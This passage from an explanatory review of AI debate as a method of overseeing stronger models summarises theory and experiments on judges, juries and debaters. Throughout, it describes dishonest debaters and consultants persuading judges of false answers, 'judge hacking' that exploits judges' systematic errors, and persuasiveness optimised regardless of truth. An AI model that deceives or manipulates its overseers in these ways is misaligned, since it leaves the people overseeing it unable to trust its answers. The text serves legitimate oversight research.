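Each step is small enough for a person to assess, and the models are assumed to know what that person would say. An honest challenger can therefore find a flaw by going through the text, which takes about as much work as doing the task, even if the liar has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the text is, so in principle a rater who sees a few sentences could provide the feedback for an entire legal contract.

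The 2023 paper also covers judgements on which people disagree. Suppose the task is to review studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. The claimant leaves out one study as badly flawed and predicts that 75% of raters would agree. If the challenger objects, human raters judge the study, and the claimant wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. If the challenger accepts the prediction, the debaters draw the answer at random, with a 75% chance that the study counts as badly flawed, and go on to the next step.

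A liar who controlled these draws could pick a series of individually plausible answers that led to a very unlikely conclusion. Irving and colleagues raised this problem but left it open. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, each debater contributes a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and the fractional part of the sum determines the answer. The result is random as long as at least one of the numbers is.

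Small errors could still add up over thousands of judgements. The theorem therefore assumes a limit $K$ on how sensitive the final answer is to them. If the probability of every judgement shifts by at most $\varepsilon$, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than $K\varepsilon$. The judge then accepts a true claim at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 40%. That guarantees a truth advantage of only 20 points, but repeating the debate and taking the majority result can bring it arbitrarily close to 100.

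The number of human judgements depends on $K$ and not on the length of the argument. With $K = 1$, the published protocol's formula requires about 20 million ratings to settle a single objection. The protocol shows how the number of judgements grows, but it is not a practical procedure. The researchers also verified the theorem in Lean, a program for checking proofs, with somewhat different constants.

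Spelling everything out also takes the debaters a lot of work. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes software. It would have to document how and why every piece of code works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The debaters in the list example, by contrast, had to go into detail only where they disagreed.

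### Making the prover find the mistake

The 2025 protocol returns to discussing one part at a time but changes who has to find an error. A prover argues for an answer, and an estimator assigns each part of the argument a probability of being true.

1. The prover states its answer, and the estimator gives a probability for the main claim.
2. The prover bets that this probability is too high or too low, or declines to bet.
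3. The prover breaks the claim into a few subclaims that together should settle it.
4. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together. The prover gains if these show an error in the direction it predicted and loses if they show the opposite.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the two repeat the process with it, starting with a new bet on its probability.
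6. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim, and the bet depends on how far the estimator's probability was from that judgement.

The prover also gets a small reward at the start if its answer agrees with the estimator's first estimate. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

In the obfuscated proof of $F$, which has 1,024 claims, the estimator correctly gives $F$ a probability of 0. When the prover splits $F$ in two, the estimator puts the chance that exactly one half is true at 100%, and the chance for each half at 50%. The probability for each part rises to 75% after the second split, 87.5% after the third, and 1,023/1,024 after the tenth. These probabilities are consistent with one another, so the prover can expect no gain from the bets along the way. At the end, it can bet that the last estimate was too low. It will win 1/1,024 of a point in each of 1,023 debates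 out of 1,024, and lose 1,023/1,024 of a point in the remaining one. Its average gain is therefore zero, even if the estimator cannot locate the error.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this. For every prover, there is an estimator whose probabilities the prover cannot, on average, tell from the truth, and which needs only moderately more computing power than the prover. The bound on that computing power contains a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims per round, which is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten. The proof constructs the estimator from the true answers, which nobody has in practice, so it shows that a good estimator exists, but whether training would find one has to be tested by experiment.

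An honest prover can struggle to refute a dishonest estimator. Suppose a true claim depends on 1,000 steps, all correct. The estimator can say that exactly one step is wrong but that it doesn't know which. The main claim then looks certainly false, but the estimator's probability for each step is only 0.1 percentage points too low, so the prover gains almost nothing by challenging any one step.

To exclude such cases, the theorem requires a stable argument. An argument is $\rho$-stable if the following holds for every $\varepsilon$: when each subclaim's answer has at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a $\rho\varepsilon$ chance of changing. For 1,000 steps that must all be right, $\rho$ is 1,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a claim about what most studies of a drug have found. If 400 of 600 studies found that it works, the majority disappears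 only once 100 of those 400 are overturned. To cast full doubt on the majority, the estimator must give each of the 400 a 25% chance of being wrong, so $\rho$ is 4. The prover can profit from an error of 25 percentage points. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, which made its main theorem wrong. A revision of July 2026 corrected it.)

If the prover has a stable argument and knows the answers to all its subclaims, it can secure an average reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the depth of the argument. Against a good estimator, a prover can't earn much more than that amount multiplied by the share of questions it answers correctly. A prover trained to maximise its reward should therefore learn to answer correctly. But the guaranteed reward is small, only 1/4,096 when $\rho = 4$ and $d = 5$. Training would need roughly $\rho^d$ debates, about 1,000 in this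 example, before the rewards gave a useful signal.

When an argument is unstable, a dishonest prover still can't expect to profit, but an honest one may lose, so the protocol may reject some true claims. This would affect mathematical proofs most, because one bad step can invalidate a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply Lean proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and use the protocol for the empirical parts. They also stress that the guarantee concerns average rewards and doesn't ensure a correct verdict on every question. They see the protocol as one component of a safety case that still has many gaps.

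### How little the judge has to read

Debate also takes up the judge's time. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how many bits of the question and the debate a judge must read to decide correctly. In a calculation with 1,048,576 elementary operations, for example, the claimant writes down the result of each operation, and the challenger uses a 20-bit address to identify one as wrong. The judge reads the address, the result at that place and the operation's two inputs, 23 bits in all. For a calculation of size $s$, the judge needs to read at most $\log_2 s + 3$ bits.

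They use the same trick on the judge's own reasoning to show that this works for everything in PSPACE. For a question of $n$ bits, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only as fast as $\log n$. No debate can do substantially better if the answer depends on every bit of the question. The debaters again have unlimited computing power, so the result doesn't help with obfuscated arguments, where the difficulty lies in finding the wrong operation. All these theorems are about the verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict does not constrain everything else a truthful debater conveys.

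### When the judge makes mistakes

A judge who reads only 23 bits has to read them correctly. In the list example, suppose the judge always misreads one of the 1,048,576 numbers, taking a 1 for a 7. A liar who knows this can claim a total that is 6 too high and put the whole error in that number. The opponent correctly challenges the half with the false total 20 times, but the judge then looks up the number, sees a 7, and rules for the liar. This judge reads more than 99.9999% of the numbers correctly but gets every debate against this liar wrong. Occasional random misreadings would do much less damage, because a liar couldn't predict them.

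Judge hacking means winning a debate by exploiting the judge's systematic errors. With human judges, an obvious target is a false belief they already hold. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one agrees with its conclusion. Their theory suggests that once a judge is good enough, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can achieve, but they didn't know whether people are that good. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues allowed for judgements that vary at random, but left open what happens when judges are consistently wrong about some questions. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues showed in 2026 that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argued on theoretical grounds that diverse juries might reduce the risk.

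How much a jury helps depends on how good its members are. If three judges decide independently and each is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p).$$

The first term is the chance that all three judges are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. At $p = 0.7$, this gives $0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4\%$. At $p = 0.4$, it gives $0.064 + 0.288 = 35.2\%$. In a debate between two equal models, the majority vote therefore widens a truth advantage from 40 points to about 57, but it also widens a disadvantage from 20 points to about 30. With seven judges, the accuracies would be 87.4% and 29.0%. A larger jury lowers accuracy on exactly the questions where a common misconception or a skilful liar fools most people.

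The formula also assumes that the judges' errors are independent. Suppose that each of three judges is wrong on 30% of questions. If they are all wrong on the same questions, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single judge. The majority is always right if no two judges are ever wrong on the same question, which is a reason to choose judges who differ from one another.

It applies to the misread number as well. If three judges each misread a different number, a liar can put its error where one of them will miss it, but the other two will outvote that judge. To win, the liar would need a number that two judges misread. Three copies of the same model would probably share most of their mistakes, so they would offer little protection. In Carro and colleagues' tests, weighted voting improved the accuracy of human panels, but no way of combining language-model judges significantly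 improved their accuracy.

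## Judged debates in which only the debaters have the text

The science-fiction stories that Michael and colleagues used came from QuALITY, a 2022 reading test with multiple-choice questions about texts several thousand words long. Readers with unlimited time can agree on the answers, so the test has an answer key. Four studies published between 2022 and 2024 used QuALITY to test debate. Their results ranged from no benefit to a large one, partly because they compared debate with different baselines.

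### Arguments on top of the evidence

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 freelance writers to argue for one of two answers to a question about a story. Writers had up to 500 characters for each argument and picked one to three short snippets from the story to support it. When a judge chose a writer's answer, the writer earned a bonus of 10 cents if the answer was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds per question with the whole story on screen. They saw the story alone, with the snippets, or with both the snippets and the arguments.

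Judges did better with snippets, but adding arguments didn't help them further. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had misled hurried readers and that careful readers had found the most tempting. On these, judges scored 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with snippets and 71.7% with snippets and arguments. The order was the same on the other questions. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments, in some cases after finding them too misleading.

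The writers hadn't replied to each other, which might explain the result. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added written rebuttals. The study also selected the better half of 32 judges, gave them up to five minutes per judgement and let them abstain. Without arguments, these judges were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.1%. With the opening arguments the figures were 72.8% and 20.4%, and with the rebuttals 72.2% and 20.7%. None of these differences was statistically significant, and stronger incentives to abstain when unsure didn't produce an effect either.

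This comparison is demanding because judges who saw no arguments still had the snippets that both sides had selected, and some time with the story. The experiments therefore tested whether written arguments help a judge who already has both sides' evidence, and found no measurable benefit. They left open whether debate helps a judge who can learn about the story only through the debaters, and whether two debaters are better than one adviser.

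### Skilled human debaters

Michael and colleagues let only the debaters read the story. Their 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debating team. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations verified by the software. The judge could ask questions, stated a probability after every round, and lost a few points for each extra round.

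In 154 debates between people, judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% with human consultants (p = .04). That is a truth advantage of 68 points instead of 48. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0, and revealed less of the story, 3.5% against 5.8% in consultancies. Judges were still overconfident, as they were right in 88% of the debates where they ended up at least 95% sure.

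When GPT-4 debated instead of people, debate brought no benefit over consultancy, with judges scoring 78% in debates and 80% in consultancies. GPT-4 was poor at finding evidence, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. Replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised accuracy by 6 points in debate and lowered it by 6 in consultancy. Neither change was statistically significant, but Khan and colleagues later found the same pattern with many more debaters.

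The comparison between debate and consultancy wasn't fully controlled. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but didn't develop consultancy until June, and the group of participants changed in between. They reran the analysis with partial controls for this.

### Three rounds, 900 words and a quotation checker

Khan and colleagues used models as debaters and put much more work into making them persuasive. They kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and that fewer than half of the readers with 45 seconds had. Each question paired the correct answer with the most tempting wrong one. A debate then went as follows:

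1. Two copies of a model read the story, and each argues for its assigned side. They write at the same time and see each other's arguments only after the round.
2. There are three rounds. The instructions suggest making a case in the first, attacking the opponent's in the second and answering the attack in the third.
3. Each argument has at most 150 words. A consultant gets 300, so the judge never reads more than 900 words from the speakers under either protocol.
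4. Software checks the quotations, ignoring punctuation and capital letters.
5. If the judge is a model, it reads each debate twice, with the two answers in swapped positions.

Several of these rules compensate for weaknesses in the model judges. In trial runs, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo favored longer arguments, even when they were worse. It sometimes reversed its verdict when the answers swapped places, while remaining more than 98% confident. With early versions of its instructions, it also gave as much weight to unverified quotations as to verified ones. A debater trained to win could have used any of these weaknesses for judge hacking. Khan and colleagues found and patched them by hand, but that approach doesn't address weaknesses that go unnoticed.

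The researchers used best-of-N selection to make the debaters more persuasive without retraining them. The model writes, say, 16 versions of its next argument. A second model, without access to the story, is given each version next to a dummy reply that only says the opponent is wrong. The debater then uses the version that produces the highest confidence in its answer from the second model. In one example, a debater had to argue that a story's narrator didn't regard a man called Gorb as a hero. One version scored 99.98% and another 95.4%, so the debater used the first. The selection doesn't use the answer key, so it favors persuasive arguments whether or not the debater's answer is correct.

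Judges reached the accuracies below when GPT-4 Turbo was the debater or consultant and each argument was chosen from 16 versions. The corresponding truth advantages, in points, are in parentheses.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 48% (−4) | 54% (8) | 76% (52) |
| People | 60% (20) | 78% (56) | 88% (76) |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%. Compared with judging without help, debate raised the truth advantage by 56 points for both model and human judges, while consultancy raised it by 12 points for models and 36 for people. Human judges therefore did better than models mainly when they heard from a single consultant. This comparison is rough, because the people who judged without help answered a different set of questions.

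The main test with human judges used 47 questions and 953 judgements from 21 people, and debate's lead over consultancy was statistically significant. The figures for model judges also come from a small set of questions, but debate beat consultancy on a set of 400 as well, whichever model judged. Letting the human judges question the debaters made no difference to the judges' accuracy, which surprised the researchers. Combining several people's judgements, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Each judge had read a separate debate on the question, so pooling averaged out the debaters' mistakes as well as the judges'.

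### Separate ratings for the true and the false side

To study what happens as debaters improve, Khan and colleagues measured the persuasiveness of 20 debaters built from GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. The debaters also differed in how many versions of an argument they chose from, and some revised their arguments after criticism from another model. The researchers used a Swiss-style tournament, which pairs debaters with similar records. It took 40 matches, compared with the 190 needed for every debater to play every other. Each match covered 291 questions, and the debaters argued both sides of every question.

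The researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, a system developed for chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Each debater got an overall rating, plus a rating $E^C$ for arguing the correct answer and a rating $E^I$ for arguing the incorrect one. When a model debates a copy of itself, the chance that the true side wins is

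$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(E^C - E^I)/400}}.$$

An accuracy of 76% means odds of 0.76 to 0.24, or about 3.2 to 1. Solving for the gap gives

$$E^C - E^I = 400 \log_{10}\frac{0.76}{0.24} \approx 200.$$

For comparison, GPT-4 Turbo choosing from 16 versions had an overall rating of 141, averaged over three model judges, and GPT-3.5 Turbo choosing from 16 had −60. GPT-4 Turbo's advantage from arguing for the truth was therefore about as large as its lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo. Human judges' 88% accuracy corresponds to a gap of about 346 points.

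The overall rating is useful because developers can calculate it without knowing the correct answers. They could therefore train models to raise it on questions that nobody can answer yet. Whether they should depends on how the gap between the true and false sides changes as the rating rises.

### Two opposite slopes

Debaters with higher overall ratings gained more from arguing for the correct answer. When Khan and colleagues had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions, judges were more accurate with the more persuasive debaters. With consultants, however, judges were less accurate the more often the consultant won.

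Part of the consultancy result is arithmetic. Let $w$ be the consultant's average success rate, $(p_T + p_F)/2$. Since $p_T$ can't exceed 1, $p_F$ must be at least $2w - 1$, and so

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_T - p_F) \le \tfrac{3}{2} - w.$$

If a consultant wins 60% of the time, the judge can be at most 90% accurate. At an 80% win rate the limit is 70%, and a consultant who always wins leaves the judge at 50%. Khan and colleagues added that last point to the data when they fitted a line to the consultancy results. It follows from logic rather than observation, and it helps pull the line down. They also suggest why judges become less accurate as real consultants grow more persuasive. Models trained on human ratings already argue well for true answers and badly for false ones, so selecting for persuasiveness mostly improves the arguments for false answers.

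Debate has no such ceiling. Two copies of a model compete for a single verdict, so their average win rate is always 50%, however persuasive they are. If both sides improve by 100 Elo points, accuracy stays the same. If the true side gains 150 points and the false side gains 100, a 200-point lead for the true side grows to 250, and accuracy rises from 76% to about 81%. Accuracy would fall if the false side gained more. Having an opponent makes it possible for accuracy to rise as debaters become more persuasive, but something else has to make the true side improve faster.

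On these questions, the truthful debater's advantage probably comes from the story itself. Khan and colleagues read all 161 cases in which a human judge chose wrongly and tagged the causes. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge hadn't managed to get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer, and a more skilful consultant would hide it better. In 67% of the failed debates, the debater with the correct answer had chosen its quotations badly, often missing one that would have settled the matter. A more skilful debater would have found that quotation, and its opponent could not have removed it from the story. In the economists' terms, a debater who withholds a test report faces an opponent who has the same report and an incentive to show it.

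Michael and colleagues had found much the same with human debaters. The honest side made poor use of the evidence in 46% of the failed debates, and judges couldn't extract the evidence in 52% of the failed consultancies.

This evidence is one-sided, though, because looking only at wrong verdicts will naturally turn up mistakes by the side that should have won. There may be as many debates that the judge got right only because the false side argued badly, and better debaters would turn some of these into errors. Michael and colleagues recognised this problem. Finding such debates would require inventing a better lie and guessing whether the judge would have believed it.

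It's also unclear how much the debaters' replies to each other matter. Model judges did best after one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5 Turbo got much worse after that, whereas more rounds should help if truth wins because each side can expose the other's errors. Seeing both sides' quotations may already give a judge most of the benefit. The results in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* are consistent with this. On hard questions from the same test, accuracy was 56.7% with one consultant, 62.0% with two who don't reply to each other, and 65.7% with debate.

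### Removing the quotations, and changing the judge

Khan and colleagues tested how much quotations matter by running the experiment with arguments only, with quotations only, and with both. Judges did worse without quotations. They did best with quotations only, so adding the debaters' arguments helped the false side more than the true one.

That fits the null results from 2022. Parrish and colleagues also found that judges did best with the selected passages and no arguments, although their difference was small. The two studies have opposite-sounding titles, but both suggest that advocates help on QuALITY by finding the right passage. Khan and colleagues add that two opposed advocates give a judge who cannot read the story much more of the useful evidence than one does.

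When Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the same tournament debates, they too were more accurate with stronger debaters, though less accurate overall than GPT-4 Turbo. They were also worse at telling good debaters from bad ones, so a weaker judge provides a weaker signal for training. In a match between one of the strongest debaters and a GPT-3.5 Turbo variant, GPT-4 Turbo gave the weaker side 18% of the verdicts, Claude 2.1 gave it 25%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave it 30%.

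Human judges showed a similar pattern. When the debaters were GPT-4 models, people judging debates without interaction were between 86% and 92% accurate in every experiment. They were less accurate when the debaters were Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5 Turbo, but about as accurate with one as with the other, even though ratings based on model judges put the two 139 Elo points apart. Models and people aren't persuaded by quite the same things, so these ratings may be a poor guide to how a debater will do with people.

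The rise in accuracy with debaters' skill looks more fragile when a different model selects the arguments. In the main experiment, GPT-4 Turbo both selected the best versions of the arguments and judged the debates. When the base version of GPT-4 selected them instead, accuracy was lower and rose less clearly with skill. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the two models' different preferences. The benefit of optimising for persuasiveness may therefore depend on knowing the judge's preferences, which a debater would also need to know for judge hacking.

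### A small replication

Anthony Fleming reran the published code with GPT-4 Turbo in every role and posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*. The run covered 40 questions under each condition and cost about $60. The judge was right on 40% of questions with no help, 82.5% with debate, 75% when it could also question the debaters, and 85% when it could read the story.

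The judge was right 97.5% of the time when the consultant argued for the correct answer, but only 32.5% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one. The consultant's success rates were therefore 97.5% and 67.5%, a truth advantage of 30 points. The judge's two accuracy figures average to 65%, although Fleming's table gives an average of 57.5% for consultancy. The consultant won 82.5% of the time overall. By the formula above, a judge facing a consultant who wins that often can be right at most 67.5% of the time, so 65% is close to the limit.

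Fleming's results confirm that debate helps a judge who can't see the story, and that a single consultant is risky. The debate figure is higher than Khan and colleagues' 76%, but with 40 questions its standard error is 6 points, so the difference could be chance. The run used the same code, the same kind of questions and one of the original models, so it can't show that the result holds in other settings. Fleming also left out best-of-N selection to save money, so the run didn't test either slope.

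### How far the result reaches

Some readers objected to the title *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They argued that it sounds like a general law, and that people who read only the title might conclude that persuasive models are good for the truth in every setting. One suggested changing "Leads" to "Led". Others accepted the title but wanted the abstract to say that the finding came from one dataset, with debaters who knew more than the judge. The researchers agreed that the abstract needed more caveats.

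The objection seems fair. In the paper's own consultancy results, judges were less accurate with more persuasive models, so even within the experiment the title's claim holds only when there is an opponent. The researchers add that their debaters differed from the judge only in having the story, whereas future systems may also reason better than their supervisors. They also don't know whether debate would work with deceptive models.

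The choice of questions also favours the truth. Every reader with enough time had found the correct answer in the text, so the text always contained good evidence for the true side. Choosing questions this way makes the answer key reliable, but it leaves out questions where the evidence is thin or supports the wrong answer. Even among the questions that were kept, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations in 26% of the failed debates, and it depended on large inferences beyond the text in 14%.

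The design may reward retrieving evidence more than reasoning about it. The stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations, and of 16 human judges who filled in a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations. A model could raise its rating considerably just by getting better at searching a long text, and GPT-4 Turbo was probably better at this than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Finding the right passage helps a supervisor who has no time to read everything, but it won't help a judge who has all the relevant material and can't follow the argument.

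Khan and colleagues ran their experiments between November 2023 and January 2024, and the slopes cover only the range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 Turbo. For GPT-4 Turbo, choosing from 32 versions instead of 16 brought no gain in persuasiveness. Models have since become much better at reading long texts and at arguing, so 76% and 54% are weak evidence of how a current model would do. A repeat of the experiment would also need to measure the judge's accuracy without help again, because the stories are in the public domain and a newer judge may have memorized them.

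Khan and colleagues had first tried debate without a hidden text. With GPT-4 as both debater and judge, debate did worse than the best single-model method on nine of ten benchmarks, all except TruthfulQA. When the weaker Claude 2 judged GPT-4's debates, it did no better than when it answered alone. The researchers thought Claude 2 wasn't good enough at weighing arguments. Wrong answers on many of these benchmarks were also hard to defend.

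## Judged debates in which the judge sees the same material

Like Claude 2 in those trials, supervisors will often have all the material but too little skill to weigh the arguments. For example, a person reviewing a model's program can read every line and still miss the bug. An opponent who points out the bug should help, as long as the reviewer can tell a real bug from an invented one.

### Assigned sides on nine tasks

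*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three, only the debaters had the source text. In five, the judge saw the same material as the debaters: mathematics word problems, logic puzzles, TruthfulQA and two sets of exam questions. The ninth used questions with images, which both the judge and the debaters could see. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and four models of different strength judged.

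Debate beat consultancy on all types of task. Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is easy to beat, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half of the time. Comparing debate with the same judge answering unaided is harder on debate:

| Judge | Only the debaters have the text | Everyone has the same material |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = .037) |
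| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to benefit much from debate, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself and so was no less capable than the debaters. That leaves the two middle judges as the best stand-ins for a human supervisor, and debate helped them slightly or not at all. Only one judge's results therefore suggest that debate helps, and p = .037 is weak evidence given the number of comparisons.

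Changing the format made little difference. One round worked as well as three, and letting debaters pick the most persuasive of four drafts didn't help the judge. Asking judges to reason step by step before ruling tended to make them less accurate, if it had any effect. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weak judges then relied on their own reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning. They also point out that developers train models mostly to answer questions, so judging a debate may be an unfamiliar task.

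They read 24 transcripts in which Gemini 1.5 Pro had ruled for the false side. Twelve were logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical error of its own. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument. This failure is worrying because the honest debater lost despite doing what debate theory requires. The other 12 errors, on TruthfulQA questions, were more varied. In six, the question was ambiguous and the false side chose an interpretation that suited its answer.

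Like Khan and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues rated each of five debaters separately for arguing the true and the false side. Every debater did better with the true answer. Some of this must come from the judge's own knowledge, since the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, could solve many of the problems and would have ruled for the truth whoever argued for it. On the tasks with shared material, the true side's lead did not clearly grow as debaters became more persuasive. The growth seen on QuALITY may therefore not carry over to problems where the judge's weakness is reasoning.

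### People judging unfamiliar claims

Carro and colleagues collected one judgement from each of 507 people on the study's 10 little-known topics. Each person first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that humans have or haven't built supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two more specific claims, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and in most conditions chose between those claims again.

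In the supersonic example, the true claim was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false claim was that the government had funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable. The debater with the true claim cited Concorde, which entered service in 1976. Its opponent replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. The rules required each debater to keep to a general position, so the false side had to deny that reliable supersonic airliners existed. This stopped the debaters from converging on the same answer, but it probably also made the false side easier to reject for anyone who remembered Concorde.

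Of the people who judged alone, 92 read a debate about the claim they were judging. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). Another 80 people talked to a consultant, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The rates at which people changed their minds show the difference more clearly:

| | Gave up a wrong answer | Gave up a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| After debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
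| After consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

The consultant moved people about equally often in either direction. It also raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

The 16-point gain from debate is probably too high, because this group started well below 50% and had more room to improve. Their final accuracy was 9 points above the consultancy group's, a difference that chance could easily produce in samples of this size. Two other groups, which both started near 50%, read debates in the same way before discussing them with others. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group of 127 people and from 50.5% to 54.3% in another of 105, though neither change was statistically significant alone. Across all three groups, 324 people in total, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, which raised the truth advantage from −3 points to 17. There were 58 beneficial flips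 and 25 harmful ones, and chance would very rarely produce a split that uneven. The gain is probably nearer 10 points than 16, but the evidence that it exists is stronger than in the main result alone.

Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. Their accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the first question, but this was not significantly better than guessing. More confident judgements after a debate tended to be more accurate. When Carro and colleagues kept only those made with at least 75% confidence, accuracy rose from 61% to 74%.

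*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* also grouped its judges by their prior beliefs, and people's accuracy on COVID-19 claims rose by 7 points in that study. Most people already had opinions about the pandemic, whereas few are likely to have strong views on mirror-image molecules, one of the topics in Carro and colleagues' newer study. Weaker opinions may be easier to correct, and people who started out less confident in the newer study gained about 4 points more than the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant.

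### Models judging the same claims

Carro and colleagues' model judges, given no instructions about what to believe, already knew most of the answers, scoring about 80% on average before reading a debate. Of the five commercial models, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Gemini 3 Flash went from 92.9% to 96.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed near 91%, and GPT-4o fell from 86.4% to 84.9%. Claude Sonnet 4 lost 6 points after debates and 8 after consultancies. All three small open models got worse, and Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, no better than guessing between two answers.

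Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the judge is weaker than the debaters, but not too much weaker. They think Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to Claude Opus 4.5, which argued both sides, and the open models too far below it. They call this explanation tentative, and it doesn't fit the data very well. GPT-5.2 is newer than Claude Sonnet 4 and probably stronger, yet it was the one model that benefited from debate. People were presumably furthest from the debaters in ability, and they benefited too.

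The researchers instructed model judges to hold a particular general belief, so that some would start out wrong. With Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy and debate had opposite effects. Consultancy moved both groups towards 50%, from 92% to 75% for judges with the true belief and from 11% to 21% for those with the false one. Debate moved the groups slightly further apart, from 91.4% to 93.4% and from 13.1% to 8.1%, although neither shift was significant. This may be because a debate always includes an argument for the belief the judge already holds.

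Other models were easier to correct. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro judges with the false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, and the model's overall accuracy rose from 50.3% to 60.1%. But these figures may partly measure how models follow instructions. Judges were instructed to answer from the assigned perspective and also to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, and models may differ in which instruction they follow more closely.

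### Juries and panels

Carro and colleagues sorted 216 people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and counted each group's votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debates and 62.5% after them. The second figure is almost exactly the 62.8% expected from three independent judges who are each right 58.6% of the time. Weighting votes by confidence raised the figures to 45.8% before and 65.3% after. These groups reuse individual judgements from the main experiments, so they show what voting adds and are not further evidence that debate works.

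Discussion did not significantly change people's accuracy. When people discussed the debate in a chat room, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. When people talked with two language models, one arguing for each claim, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%.

The panels of models test whether truth persuades when neither side has an overall advantage in numbers. For every debate, Carro and colleagues assembled one panel where most judges had the true belief in their instructions and one where most had the false belief. The two panels differed in a single judge, so the majorities were always 2 to 1 or 4 to 3. The judges read the debate, gave their answers, and then exchanged arguments over three rounds. The table shows how often judges in the minority after the debate switched sides during the discussion.

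| Panel | Correct judges who switched | Wrong judges who switched |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges from a mix of models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges from a mix of models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels of identical models, correct minorities gave way more often than wrong ones, even though they faced less confident majorities. If truth were more persuasive, the opposite should have happened, but the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers controlled for confidence (p = .22). In mixed panels the pattern reversed, and the difference was significant with seven judges but not with three.

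Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels of seven identical judges fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. Accuracy fell more when three identical judges were required to agree, from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of that loss came from panels that had started with a correct majority.

The judges in the mixed panels were different models and also had different demographic personas, so either kind of diversity could explain why these panels were better at reaching the truth. The result could also have come from weaker false beliefs. The instructions to hold a false belief worked least well in the mixed panels, and a judge that never fully accepted its false belief will be easier to persuade that it is false.

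### When the model chooses its own answer

A developer using debate to check a model's work would have the model give its own best answer, rather than assign it a wrong one half of the time, and the supervisor would decide whether to accept that answer. Kenton and colleagues studied this case using the consultancies and debates in which a speaker's assigned answer matched the one Gemini 1.5 Pro gave on its own. Gemini's own answers were correct on 84% of questions with shared material and 71% of those with images.

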